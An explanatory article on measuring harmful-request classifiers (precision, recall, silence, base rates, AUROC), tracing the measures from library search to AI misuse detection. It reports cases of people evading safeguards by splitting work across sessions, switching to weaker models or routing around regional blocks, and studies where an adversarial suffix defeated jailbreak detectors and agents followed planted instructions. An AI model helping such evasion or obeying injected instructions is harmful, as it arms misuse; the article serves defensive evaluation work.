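# Precision and recall in classifiers that detect harmful AI requests: what missed requests do to reported safety

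## What do precision and recall measure, and what is "silence"?

A harmful-request classifier is an automated system that scores the danger of a request to an AI model, or of the model's reply, and triggers an action when the score passes a set threshold. AI developers run these classifiers alongside their models to keep people from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks and similar misuse. The classifier is usually a separate system, smaller and cheaper to run than the model that answers, because it has to process every request.

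Developers can give a classifier several kinds of input. The simplest is the text of the request, often with the earlier turns of the conversation, which lets the classifier act before the model starts replying. A classifier that reads the reply acts later but has more information. For example, a question that looks like homework may get an answer that clearly isn't, and the system can cut that answer off partway. Developers can also use the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A small classifier trained on those numbers, called a probe, adds little computation because the model already produces them.

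Once a score passes the threshold, the system may block the request, so the user gets a refusal or an answer that is cut off. It may fall back to a less capable model. Or it may let the answer through and send the exchange for review by a person or a slower automated check. A request that triggers any of these actions counts as flagged.

The effect of a false alarm, a harmless request that the classifier flagged, depends on what the system does next. If the system blocks the request, a nurse who asks about a toxic dose gets no answer. If it falls back, she gets a weaker answer, and if it only flags the request for review, she may never notice. The choice of action has no effect on a miss, a dangerous request that the classifier did not flag. That request reaches the model as if there were no classifier, and only the model's own training might lead it to refuse.

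Recall is the share of dangerous requests that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are dangerous. Both measures are about seventy years old and come from research on document search, which uses "relevant" instead of "dangerous" and "retrieved" instead of "flagged".

### Two measures from document search

Kent, Berry and colleagues (1955) proposed precision and recall in *Machine literature searching VIII. Operational criteria for designing information retrieval systems*. Recall has always had that name, but accounts differ on what precision was first called. White (2022), in *1949 – 1959 The dawn of computers*, says it was "pertinency". Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, says it was "relevance", and that the measure was renamed precision because of the confusion this caused.

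Precision and recall became standard measures through tests at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon compared ways of indexing technical papers. In an earlier contest, two groups had each indexed about 15,000 documents and searched their own index, but they could not agree on which results were relevant. Cleverdon (1991) recalls in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* that after two days of meetings, the groups were still arguing about the meaning of the first question.

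Cleverdon's first test avoided the dispute. His team indexed 18,000 papers under four systems and collected 1,200 search questions, each based on one paper in the collection. A search succeeded if it found that paper, and the success rate was roughly 74 to 82% across the four systems. These figures measure only recall, because a search that found the right paper counted as a success even if it also returned many useless ones.

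A test by the Cranfield team showed that recall alone can hide a large difference between two indexes. The team compared an index of metallurgical literature at Western Reserve University with a Cranfield index of the same papers. *Evaluation of Information Systems* (1967), the US National Bureau of Standards' annotated bibliography of the early tests, reports that recall was similar on the stricter of two standards of relevance, at 81.4% for the Western Reserve index and 85.3% for Cranfield's. Precision was 7.5% for Western Reserve and 16.2% for Cranfield, so users had to go through about thirteen papers to find each relevant one in the Western Reserve index, and about six in Cranfield's.

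The same project gave the first experimental evidence of a trade-off between recall and precision. Cleverdon and his colleagues cut the number of index entries per paper from twelve to eight, then five, then three, and repeated the searches. The two measures moved in opposite directions, as the British information theorist Robert Fairthorne had predicted from theory.

Cranfield's second test also measured the trade-off between recall and precision. This time the collection had only 1,400 papers, so every paper could be checked against each of 279 questions. Six students screened the papers over three months, and the scientists who had posed the questions made the final judgements. The team then varied how many words a paper had to share with a question before the search returned it, much like adjusting the threshold in a classifier. When one shared word was enough, the searches returned 1,510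 relevant papers and 159,122 irrelevant ones, for 95% recall and 0.9% precision. When four were required, they returned 606 relevant papers and 7,359 irrelevant ones, for about 38% recall and 7.6% precision.

Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, a chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, acknowledged a long debate over whether precision and recall were the right quantities to measure. He built on them because they were the most commonly used pair and people understood them fairly well. Thirty years later, Carterette (2009), in *Precision and Recall*, described nearly all other measures of search performance as variations on one or the other, or combinations of both.

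### Silence and noise

French-language documentation science calls the shortfall in recall "silence" and the shortfall in precision *bruit*, or noise. Bertrand-Gastaldy (1986) writes in *De quelques éléments à considérer avant de choisir un niveau d'analyse* that if recall is 80%, the searcher faces a silence of 20%, which is the share of relevant documents that the search did not return. A search that returns 50 documents, of which 10 are relevant, has a precision of 20% and a noise of 80%. Librarians still teach both words, though sometimes loosely. The Université de Bordeaux's help sheet for library users, *Améliorer les résultats d'une recherche documentaire* (2026), uses silence to mean a search with no results or too few.

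For a harmful-request classifier, silence in the exact sense means the dangerous requests that the classifier does not flag or, as a rate, their share of all dangerous requests. This rate equals 1 minus recall, so a developer who reports a recall of 90% has also reported a silence of 10%.

The word "silence" is still useful because people who read through search results see the noise but not the silence. Bertrand-Gastaldy points out that noise also becomes more of a burden as the results grow longer. Discarding 30 documents from 100 takes more work than discarding 3 from 10, though the rate is 30% in both cases. The same applies to a team that reviews flagged requests by hand.

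How much silence is tolerable depends on the purpose of the search. A student who finds three of the eighteen good books on the shelf has a recall of 17%, but three books are enough for the student's purpose. An inventor about to file a patent, or a physician looking for a contraindication to a chemotherapy, searches to be sure that nothing relevant exists. According to Bertrand-Gastaldy, any recall below 100% has serious consequences for them.

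### The two-by-two table

Four counts are enough to calculate most of the measures. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless requests, and it flags 900 of the dangerous requests and 1 of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a = 900 | b = 1 (false alarm) | 901 |
| Not flagged | c = 100 (misses) | d = 999 | 1,099 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

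- Recall = a / (a + c) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%. The classifier flags nine in ten of the dangerous requests. The rest, c / (a + c), is the silence.
- Precision = a / (a + b) = 900 / 901 = 99.9%. Almost everything that the classifier flags is dangerous.
- False-positive rate = b / (b + d) = 1 / 1,000 = 0.1%. The classifier flags one harmless request in a thousand. Writers on document search call this rate fallout.
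- Prevalence = (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) = 1,000 / 2,000 = 50%. Half of all the requests in the set are dangerous. In document search the name is generality.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 1,800 / 1,901, or about 0.95. This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of the two is low.

Van Rijsbergen gives an equation that ties the first four together:

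precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the numbers above, precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.0005), or 99.9% again. This result depends on both the classifier and the prevalence of dangerous requests in the test set. Whoever assembled the test set chose a prevalence of 50%, and precision would drop if dangerous requests were rare.

A single number such as F1 is appealing because precision and recall are each easy to raise alone. *Evaluation des performances dans les SRI*, a set of French lecture slides, points out that retrieving the whole collection gives full recall but very low precision. But F1 contains a value judgement, because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Van Rijsbergen arrived at the measure through a quantity E, which is the misses plus the false alarms, divided by the number of dangerous requests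 plus the number of flagged ones. Here E is 101 / 1,901, or 0.053, and F1 is 1 − E, or 0.947. If the classifier instead missed one dangerous request and flagged 100 harmless ones, F1 would rise only to 0.952, although the number of dangerous requests that got past would fall from 100 to one. Weighted versions of the measure let the user count one error for more than the other.

Cell d of the table, the harmless requests that the classifier correctly let through, does not appear in the formulas for precision, recall or F1. Suppose the developer adds 9,000 more harmless requests to the test and the classifier lets them all through. Precision, recall and F1 do not change, but the false-positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and prevalence falls from 50% to about 9%. Leaving out cell d makes sense for a librarian, since nobody minds how many irrelevant papers stay on the shelf, but for an AI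 developer that cell includes most customers' requests.

Fairthorne had already objected to this lopsidedness in 1964, in a paper that the National Bureau of Standards abstracted. He argued that a search divides a collection into two parts, and that a measure of how well it does so should not depend on which part carries which label. Precision and recall do depend on this. If the harmless requests in the example are treated as the ones to find, recall becomes 99.9% and precision 90.9%, even though the classifier's decisions are the same. Fairthorne proposed two other measures instead. Discrimination is recall minus the false-positive rate, here 0.899. Distillation is precision minus the share of dangerous requests among those not flagged, here 0.908. Swapping the labels changes at most the sign of these measures.

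Fairthorne's objection is strongest for a balanced test set like this one. He noted that when relevant items and retrieved items are both few compared with the whole collection, his ratios are almost the same as precision and recall. His other objection is harder to dismiss. He thought precision and recall were adequate only for systems meant to find every one of a few relevant items, with some irrelevant ones allowed, and inadequate for systems meant to establish that no relevant item exists.

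### Moving the threshold

All of these figures apply to a single threshold setting. Suppose a classifier scores ten requests between 0 and 1. The five dangerous requests score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and the five harmless ones score 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The two groups' scores overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
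|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 71% | 40% | 0.83 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier raises no false alarms but misses three dangerous requests out of five. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 removes the misses, but the classifier then flags two harmless requests out of five. F1 is highest in this last row despite those false alarms. The classifier's scores are the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. A recall figure therefore doesn't show how good a classifier is unless the threshold and false-positive rate are reported with it, since any classifier can reach 100% recall by flagging everything.

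John Swets, an American psychologist who came to document search from signal detection theory, wanted to measure how well a system separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones, regardless of how readily it returns documents. He pictured the scores of the two groups as overlapping bell curves, with a single cut-off running through both. Recall is the share of relevant documents that score above the cut-off, and the false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant documents that do. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every cut-off gives a curve now usually called the receiver operating characteristic.

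The area under that curve is the AUROC. It needs the scores themselves, so the four counts of a single table are not enough to compute it, but its meaning is simple. Van Rijsbergen describes it as the percentage of correct choices when a system has to pick the relevant item from a pair, one drawn at random from each group. For a harmful-request classifier:

AUROC = the probability that a random dangerous request scores higher than a random harmless one (a tie counts as half)

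An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 25 possible pairs of one dangerous and one harmless request. The dangerous requests at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 outscore all five harmless ones, the one at 0.55 outscores four, and the one at 0.30 outscores three. The dangerous request scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88.

Van Rijsbergen found it hard to justify using the false-positive rate instead of precision. Almost everything in a large collection is irrelevant, he argued, so the rate behaves much like the number of irrelevant results divided by the size of the collection, and precision might as well replace it. Developers have a reason to use the false-positive rate that librarians lacked, because it is also the chance that a harmless request is refused. The AUROC has a different problem, which is that it is 0.88 for every row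 of the table, including the row where three in five dangerous requests go unflagged, but a deployed classifier has to run at one of those rows.

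## Is catching dangerous requests like finding documents?

Precision and recall are calculated the same way for documents and requests, but the reasons for wanting high recall differ. A librarian wants a search to return relevant documents so that people can use them, while an AI developer cares more about the requests that a classifier leaves unflagged, because those are the ones that can do harm.

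### How requests differ from documents

A searcher can often do without a missed document because another one contains the same information. A developer can't make up for a missed request in this way, because refusing one person instructions for a weapon does not make up for giving them to somebody else. Some searches are closer to the developer's problem. In legal discovery, the search for evidence in a lawsuit, the only useful item among many relevant ones may be a single "smoking gun" (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023, *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*).

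A single request is not always the right unit to count. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Anthropic's model Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group split its work over several sessions so that no single session revealed its full intent. In another, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to route goods to Russian customers through other countries. The manager's requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lookups each looked mundane. It is hard to say which of them was dangerous, because the harm was in the project as a whole.

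One flagged request may be enough to expose a project. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus. The company investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists and evaded Anthropic's regional blocks. A developer can therefore miss many requests if its goal is to find the people behind misuse, much as the student can miss many of the books, but not if its goal is to withhold the help itself.

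People can also reword dangerous requests to escape detection, but in most document searches nobody rewrites the documents to keep them from being found. Web search is the closest comparison. The Noisy Channel's *CIKM 2011 Industry Event Stephen Robertson on Why Recall Matters* (2011) summarizes a talk in which the search researcher Stephen Robertson called the web "strange" among search problems, partly because advertising sometimes turns site owners and search engines into adversaries. But site owners usually want their pages to appear in more searches, while someone who wants help with a weapon would rather not be detected at all. For example, the developer of the platform that Anthropic found routed biology requests to more permissive models. A test of that routing failed if a request that Claude would normally refuse still reached Claude.

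A classifier's recall can fall even when the classifier stays the same, because people learn which wording gets through. Cleverdon's team didn't have this problem, because they searched the same 1,400 papers each time and recall changed only when they changed the search.

The two tasks also differ in who does the judging. Blair and Maron, in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, call a document relevant if the person searching finds it useful. That person knows what she wants, and she suffers most of the consequences if she judges badly. With an AI model, the developer decides which requests count as dangerous, and the person sending the request has no say. The developer sets out its decision in a written policy, on behalf of people who may never use the model.

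*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), a paper on probes, includes one such policy for a biology classifier that has to answer yes or no. The answer is yes if the conversation provides actionable guidance for a biological weapon, or if a hypothetical or academic framing still enables real harm. It is no if the biology is clearly for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or education, and the conversation contains no attack guidance. Two developers who word these rules differently could report different recall even if their classifiers make the same decisions on the same requests. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objects to leaving these choices to companies, which he describes as making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

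Recall also gives every miss the same weight. Suppose that, of 100 dangerous requests, two could lead to mass deaths and 98 to minor fraud. A classifier that catches all 98 fraud requests but misses the other two has a recall of 98%. One that catches both of the deadliest requests and 88 of the fraud requests has a recall of 90%, though most people would rather rely on it.

### Is 90% recall much better than 80%?

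Even for document search, researchers disagree about whether recall is worth measuring. Zobel, Moffat and Park (2009), in *Against recall*, rejected several informal reasons for using it to judge ranked results. The most relevant to misuse is totality, their term for the wish to find everything. They accepted that a lawyer looking for precedents or a doctor looking for medical research may have this wish. But they argued that such a searcher's need is all or nothing, so getting 90% recall instead of 80% is "of no comfort" because she still worries about what the search missed.

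Daniel Tunkelang, a search specialist, replied on his blog, The Noisy Channel, that total recall is an aspiration, not a requirement. In his view, the all-or-nothing outcome is whether the searcher eventually settles her question, perhaps after many searches. He gave an example from his wife's pregnancy. She had gestational diabetes, and a doctor mentioned the risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. The couple spent hours looking for a comparison of this risk with the risks of a Caesarean, but found none and didn't know whether one existed. Tunkelang thought that recall in each search helps people answer such questions correctly. He agreed with the critics about ranked results, but considered recall much more useful when a search returns a set.

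Given his concession, the critics' main claim doesn't apply to classifiers, because a classifier with a threshold divides requests into flagged and unflagged sets, and nobody reads down a ranking. The all-or-nothing argument is harder to answer. It would hold for misuse if a developer knew that many catastrophic requests were coming and that any one of them could cause a catastrophe if missed. Usually the developer knows only that such a request might come. If one arrives in a year, raising recall from 80% to 90% halves the chance that it gets through, from 20% to 10%. The gain is smaller if the person can keep trying. For frauds of similar size, where the harm adds up, the same improvement halves the number missed. So 90% recall is much better than 80% in many of the cases a developer cares about, even if neither is good enough.

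Tunkelang's argument applies only partly to catching dangerous requests. A searcher who finds nothing can search again, but a classifier that misses a request may not get another chance before the model answers. Meanwhile, a person seeking help with a weapon can keep trying. His point about judging whole tasks instead of single queries does apply, since a person with a harmful project also works through many requests. Investigators also face his problem of not knowing whether there is anything to find. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but it could have missed others.

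Diaz and colleagues defend the wish to find everything on different grounds. Suppose that a search has three relevant documents, and that different people might need any one of them or any combination. That makes 2³ − 1 = 7 possible searchers, or 2ᵐ − 1 for m relevant documents. Most measures in effect average over searchers, so common needs dominate. Diaz and colleagues look at the worst-off searcher instead, following the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a decision should be judged by what it does for the worst-off person. If the three documents come at positions 1, 4 and 90 in the results, the worst-off searcher is the one who needs only the document at 90. The measure they propose, total search efficiency, depends on that position alone:

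total search efficiency = e(pₘ)

Here pₘ is the position of the last relevant document, and e is a function that decreases the further the reader has to go. Moving the second document from position 4 to position 2 does not change the result.

For a classifier, the dangerous request with the lowest score corresponds to the last document. In the earlier example with ten requests, that request scored 0.30, and a threshold low enough to catch it also flagged two of the five harmless ones. Developers have good reason to look at this score, because people who want to get past a classifier search for its weak spots, and the kind of request it scores lowest can become common. Rawls's reason for looking at the worst case doesn't apply here, because the person who sent the lowest-scoring dangerous request benefits when the classifier misses it, and the people the classifier protects are not in the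 data.

A worst-case measure is also very sensitive to labeling errors, because one mislabeled harmless request can determine the whole score. Diaz and colleagues write that evaluating recall "depends critically" on complete labels. When they randomly deleted some of the relevance labels in their test collections, two standard recall measures produced many more ties between rankings, which made it impossible to tell which of the tied rankings was better.

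### What counts as dangerous?

Lesk and Salton (1969), in *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation*, found that variations in relevance judgements made no significant difference to average recall and precision, which gives search researchers some reason not to worry about labels. Disagreements between individual judges can cancel out when averaged over many searches. A change in a misuse policy is less likely to cancel out, because it relabels a whole class of requests in the same direction.

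*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, for which 15 specialists wrote 542 biology requests. Of these, 249 are on topics with catastrophic potential, such as how to obtain dangerous pathogens. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and the remaining 144 are requests that a model should always answer. Suppose a classifier flags 240 of the catastrophic requests, 60 of the dual-use ones and 5 of the rest.

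| What counts as dangerous | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic requests only | 240 / 249 = 96% | 240 / 305 = 79% | 65 / 293 = 22% |
| Catastrophic and dual-use requests | 300 / 398 = 75% | 300 / 305 = 98% | 5 / 144 = 3% |

The classifier makes the same 542 decisions in both rows. It looks sensitive but too prone to false alarms under the narrow definition, and cautious but likely to miss a quarter of dangerous requests under the broad one. Marshall and colleagues would refuse dual-use requests from the general public and allow them from verified researchers. The right label for those 149 requests therefore depends on who is asking, which the text of a request may not reveal.

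The biology cases in Anthropic's report are harder still, because the company had account records and in one case thousands of messages, and still could not separate legitimate research from weapons work. There were five cases:

- The chikungunya grant application proposed to find mutations that enhance the virus and to select for the most harmful variants in live animals. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Similar research could lead to better vaccines. The classifier blocked the request, but the research continued, and Claude later helped to edit its outputs.
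- A researcher spent weeks with Claude planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, including mutations associated with airborne spread. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that they gave mostly clerical help.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The plan was to delete a gene that helps the virus evade the immune system and confirm that this weakens it. The same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or enhance that function. The classifier did not block it.
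- One researcher built an atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimizing them, with new painkillers as the stated goal. Some of the toxins in the atlas cause paralysis.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

The two toxin projects went largely unimpeded, which Anthropic says was "by design". Its classifier was meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. The classifier therefore missed nothing in the toxin cases under that policy, though both would count as misses under a policy against any help that could support a weapons program.

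Outside experts did not settle the labels either. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, who said that one could not determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons program. To judge that, he would look at the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, along with other evidence about the country. A second, anonymous expert thought the cases were compatible with legitimate scientists getting around regional blocks to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues. Descriptions of the work also differ. Gounder describes the orthopoxvirus project as an attempt to make the viruses better at dodging immune defenses, whereas Anthropic describes a plan to weaken them by deleting a gene.

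Someone searching for documents can say whether a result was useful, but a scientist might not be able to say whether his own request was dangerous. Anthropic describes the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A researcher who believed this could not have labelled his own requests correctly.

The classifier's recall across these five cases depends on which ones count as dangerous. The classifier blocked the grant application or other work that Anthropic describes only in the chikungunya case. If a block counts as a catch and all five cases count as dangerous, recall is one in five. If only the two projects on making viruses spread more easily count, it is one in two. If none of the five was weapons work, recall is undefined, because there was nothing to catch, and the block was a false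 alarm. Anthropic chose these cases as notable examples, so the figures don't estimate how well the classifier works in general. Even with a larger sample, someone would still have to decide which cases were dangerous. Anthropic concluded that in technical dual-use areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users.

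### Grades instead of a yes or no

Both fields have tried using grades instead of yes-or-no labels. In search, a higher grade usually means that a document would satisfy more of the people who might have typed the query. Diaz and colleagues argue that someone who cares about the worst-off searcher should ignore these differences and count every document that might satisfy anyone as relevant. This rule would work poorly for requests, because almost any question about toxins or computer networks might help somebody do harm, and a classifier that flagged all such questions would be useless to nurses and network engineers.

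Severity grades measure how bad the harm could be, so they are a reason to weight misses differently:

severity-weighted recall = total weight of the dangerous requests flagged / total weight of all dangerous requests

In the earlier example, two requests could lead to mass deaths and 98 could lead to fraud. If each of the two worst requests has a weight of 100 and each fraud request a weight of 1, recall for the classifier that catches only the fraud falls from 98% to 98 / 298, or 33%. Recall for the other classifier rises from 90% to 288 / 298, or 97%. With a weight of 5 instead of 100, both have a recall of 91%. The grades don't include weights, so whoever reports the figure has to choose them. Reporting recall separately for each grade avoids this choice, if the test has enough requests in the worst grade.

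The grades also have to be reliable. *SciHazard* (2026), a test set that covers 12 disciplines, derives a severity level from two ratings, one for how strictly international rules control the subject and one for the intent of the request. The intent rating has four steps, from defensive questions to explicit weaponization. Dual-use requests with an offensive lean can get any level from 2 to 5, depending on how strict the controls are. When experts independently graded a sample of 360 requests, they never differed by more than one level. A one-level difference may matter little in a weighted average, but it matters more for a classifier that has to block everything from a certain level up, because a disagreement across that threshold changes whether the request counts as dangerous.

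Grading requests by intent is also less reliable when people hide their intent. Anthropic considers open malice to be often a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. Grading intent from a request's wording could therefore give low grades to some of the people most able to do harm.

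## What happens to the measures when dangerous requests are rare?

In the earlier test of 2,000 requests, the classifier had a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of 99.9%, but half of those requests were dangerous. In real traffic, almost all requests are harmless. The same classifier with the same threshold could flag far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, and its precision could fall below 1%.

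### Precision depends on prevalence

Bayes' rule shows why. Write D for "the request is dangerous" and F for "the classifier flags it". Recall is then P(F | D) and precision is P(D | F), where the bar means "given". The rule converts one into the other:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

P(D) is the prevalence. P(F) is the share of all requests that the classifier flags, which consists of its catches and its false alarms:

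P(F) = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Substituting this into the rule gives van Rijsbergen's equation for precision. The same relation is easier to use as odds:

odds that a flagged request is dangerous = (recall / false-positive rate) × odds that any request is dangerous

This classifier's recall is 900 times its false-positive rate. The test set had equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests, so the odds that a flagged request was dangerous were 900 to 1.

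Suppose the classifier runs on 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. It catches 90 of the 100 dangerous requests and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 requests, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. The odds that a flagged request is dangerous are about 1 to 111, so precision is about 0.9%.

| Prevalence | Dangerous requests in 10 million | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
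|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 4,500,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90.1% | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47.4% | 0.62 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

Recall is 90% in every row. From the second row down, the number of false alarms hardly changes while the number of catches falls a thousandfold, so precision and F1 fall too. Accuracy, the share of all requests that the classifier sorts correctly, rises from 95% in the first row to 99.9% in the last. This rise is not reassuring, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.999% in the last row and miss all 100 dangerous requests.

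A precision of 0.9% is a serious problem if people review the flags, since they would have to read about 112 flagged requests to find a dangerous one. If the classifier blocks flagged requests automatically, nobody has to read them, and it wrongly refuses one in every thousand harmless requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does compared with a missed dangerous request.

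### The base-rate fallacy

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines this problem in software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. In the paper's first example, a medical test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

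Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few dozen machines that produce a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day that leave ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real. Recall affects precision much less. At the lower false-positive rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%.

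Axelsson worried that the site's one security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. No one had studied this in intrusion detection, so he relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. That research suggested that operators would lose trust in a system even if only half of its alarms were false.

Axelsson also calculated the probability that there is no intrusion when there is no alarm. This probability is close to 100% whatever the recall, because intrusions are so rare. In the example with 10 million requests, about 1 in a million unflagged requests is dangerous. If the classifier caught nothing, the figure would be 1 in 100,000, so a developer with no classifier could truthfully say that 99.999% of the requests it let through were harmless.

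### When the kinds of request change too

The table assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the classifier moves from a test set to real traffic. The calculation works well when both are known. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example from outside AI misuse, with one detector and three pools of data. In two of the pools, 100% and 82% of the items were of the kind the detector was meant to find, and its precision averaged 95.5%. Precision in the first pool had to be 100%, because the pool contained no negatives to flag by mistake. In the third pool the share was 10.5%, and precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule gives using that pool's own prevalence and recall.

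A change in prevalence alone does not affect recall or the false-positive rate, because recall is calculated only from dangerous requests and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones. But both are averages over different kinds of request, so they can change when the mix changes. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags one in ten thousand harmless cooking questions and one in fifty harmless virology questions, its false-positive rate depends on the share of harmless requests that are about virology.

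Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured such a change when they tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For one detector, they set thresholds so that it would flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, the same thresholds flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on which of four language models the detector was monitoring. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but for Llama 2, average recall over twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

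Recall varied even more with the kind of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues took 850 harmful requests and added a string of characters that an earlier attack had used to get past safeguards. The recalibrated detector caught 96.9% of the requests to Llama 3 without the string and 0.7% with it. Any overall recall figure would depend on how many attackers used that string.

Precision also depends on the mix of harmless cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors of AI agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker. In the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve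 false alarms for each attack it caught. If 0.1% did, its precision would be 0.4%. The 7.6% figure assumes that 27% of the harmless sessions are difficult cases. Precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult.

### How common are dangerous requests?

The prevalence of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption. No developer appears to have published a reliable figure for real traffic, and the available numbers measure other things.

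According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biology classifiers mistakenly did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message they had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the others came from red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards on purpose. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

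Dividing 1,197 by 133 million gives a rate of about 1 in 111,000, and dividing 62 by 133 million gives about 1 in 2.1 million. Neither is a good estimate of the rate among the public, because the contractors were using the model for work rather than for their own purposes, and a transcript may contain many exchanges. The count also leaves out any dangerous requests that Claude Sonnet 5 missed, so a better estimate would require checking a sample of unflagged traffic.

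Other figures have no useful denominator or come from a doubtful sample. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, a subset of all its bans. This is a count of the accounts it caught and can't be turned into a rate. Knostic, a company that sells AI security products, analyzed 13,455 conversations from public archives. It reports that 0.94% contained sensitive material, mostly mild or academic, and that one jailbreak succeeded. Users had shared these conversations voluntarily, which somebody planning a crime is unlikely to do.

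OpenAI publishes each model's test results in a system card. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult test conversations are "not representative of average production traffic". For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimates how often disallowed content appears in traffic that resembles real use. This estimate is closer to what a reader would want, but it covers only the model's output, so it leaves out dangerous requests that the model refused.

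So little is known about the prevalence of dangerous requests that a developer who reports a single precision figure for deployment is relying on a guess. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defenses against deceptive media, recommends giving precision over a range of plausible prevalences, as in the table above. It also suggests checking only at high-stakes decision points, to raise the prevalence among the items checked. An AI developer can similarly raise the prevalence by using a first classifier to select the requests that a second one will check.

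### Two classifiers in a row

In a two-stage design, a classifier that needs little computation scores all traffic and passes anything suspicious to one that needs more, which makes the final decision. The developer sets the first threshold low to get high recall. False alarms at this stage use some extra computation but do not themselves cause refusals, so the developer can tolerate many of them.

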